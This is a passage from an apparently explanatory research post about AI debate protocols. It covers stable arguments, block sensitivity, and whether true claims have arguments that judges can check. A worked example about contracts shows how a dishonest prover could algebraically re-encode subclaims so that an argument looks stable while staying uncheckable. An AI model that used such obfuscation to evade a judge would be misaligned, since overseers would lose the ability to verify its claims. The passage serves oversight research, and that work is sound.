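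The oracle has to answer the question at a random point, which is usually an algebraic mixture of the argument's questions rather than one of them. Chen and colleagues point out that a standard method can extend any database to cover such mixtures, so a computer with access to the data could calculate the answer. But a person who can say whether a contract includes a liability clause has no answer for a mixture of 417 parts of one contract and 593 parts of another.

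### Subclaims that nobody can answer

A prover could try the same algebra on an ordinary argument to make it look stable, as Irving noted in his reply to Kwa. He required that an argument be stable and compact, and that the prover know how to answer its own subclaims correctly. Without the last requirement, he wrote, a prover could do "silly things" such as re-encoding the problem with polynomials, which always produces plenty of independent evidence.

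In a constructed example, a prover claims that exactly 300 of a company's 1,024 contracts include a liability clause. One wrong answer about any contract changes the count, so the value is 1,024.

The prover now labels each contract with ten binary digits and replaces the questions about contracts with questions about totals. Each total has a key of ten numbers between 0 and 1,008. The weight of a contract is the product of ten factors, one for each digit of its label. If the digit is 1, the factor is the matching number *r* in the key, and if it is 0, the factor is 1 − *r*. The total is the remainder when the sum of the weights of all contracts with a liability clause is divided by 1,009.

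Any two different lists of the prover's answers disagree on at least 99% of the totals, even if they differ on only one contract. If the rule finds the list that fits the most totals and counts the contracts with a clause, changing its conclusion requires errors in almost half of the totals. Treating each total as one answer, the fractional block sensitivity has fallen from 1,024 to about 2.

But the new subclaims are useless in a debate. Each total depends on the answers for nearly all the contracts, so a prover who is mistaken about a single contract will get about 99% of the totals wrong, and a judge has to read almost every contract to check one total. Although the argument is now very stable, checking one subclaim takes about as much work as checking the original claim.

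A tester should therefore check both the fractional block sensitivity and whether the subclaims can be answered. The completeness theorems for both protocols already require an honest prover to be able to answer them. The judge must also be able to answer the questions at the bottom of the tree, so the totals cannot be among those questions, even if the prover has read every contract.

### How many true claims have stable arguments

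The papers that introduced the two protocols prove theorems about stable arguments but don't measure how often true claims have them. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and no later study appears to have settled it.

Pfau proposed investigating this with a dataset of questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the judge couldn't settle the question by checking its steps. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, much as researchers do when they advise each other on what to try next. Pfau thought it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for such questions, which makes them a good test of whether stable arguments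 exist outside convenient examples.

Irving agreed that such datasets are important. In his view, the experiments that followed Barnes's were too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers have done too little empirical work on the details. Barnes would prefer experiments that test whether well-trained human judges who study each debate closely reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap to run and shallow.

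Pfau was more concerned with the resources required. He expects language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. He thinks the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make this transfer more reliable.

A study of how common stable arguments are should count an argument only if the prover and the judge can answer its subclaims. Otherwise, algebraic re-encodings could make almost every claim look stable. The study would also have to allow for weak provers, because if one model finds no stable argument for a true claim, a better model might still find one. The failure rate would therefore measure only how many true claims the test rejects with current models.
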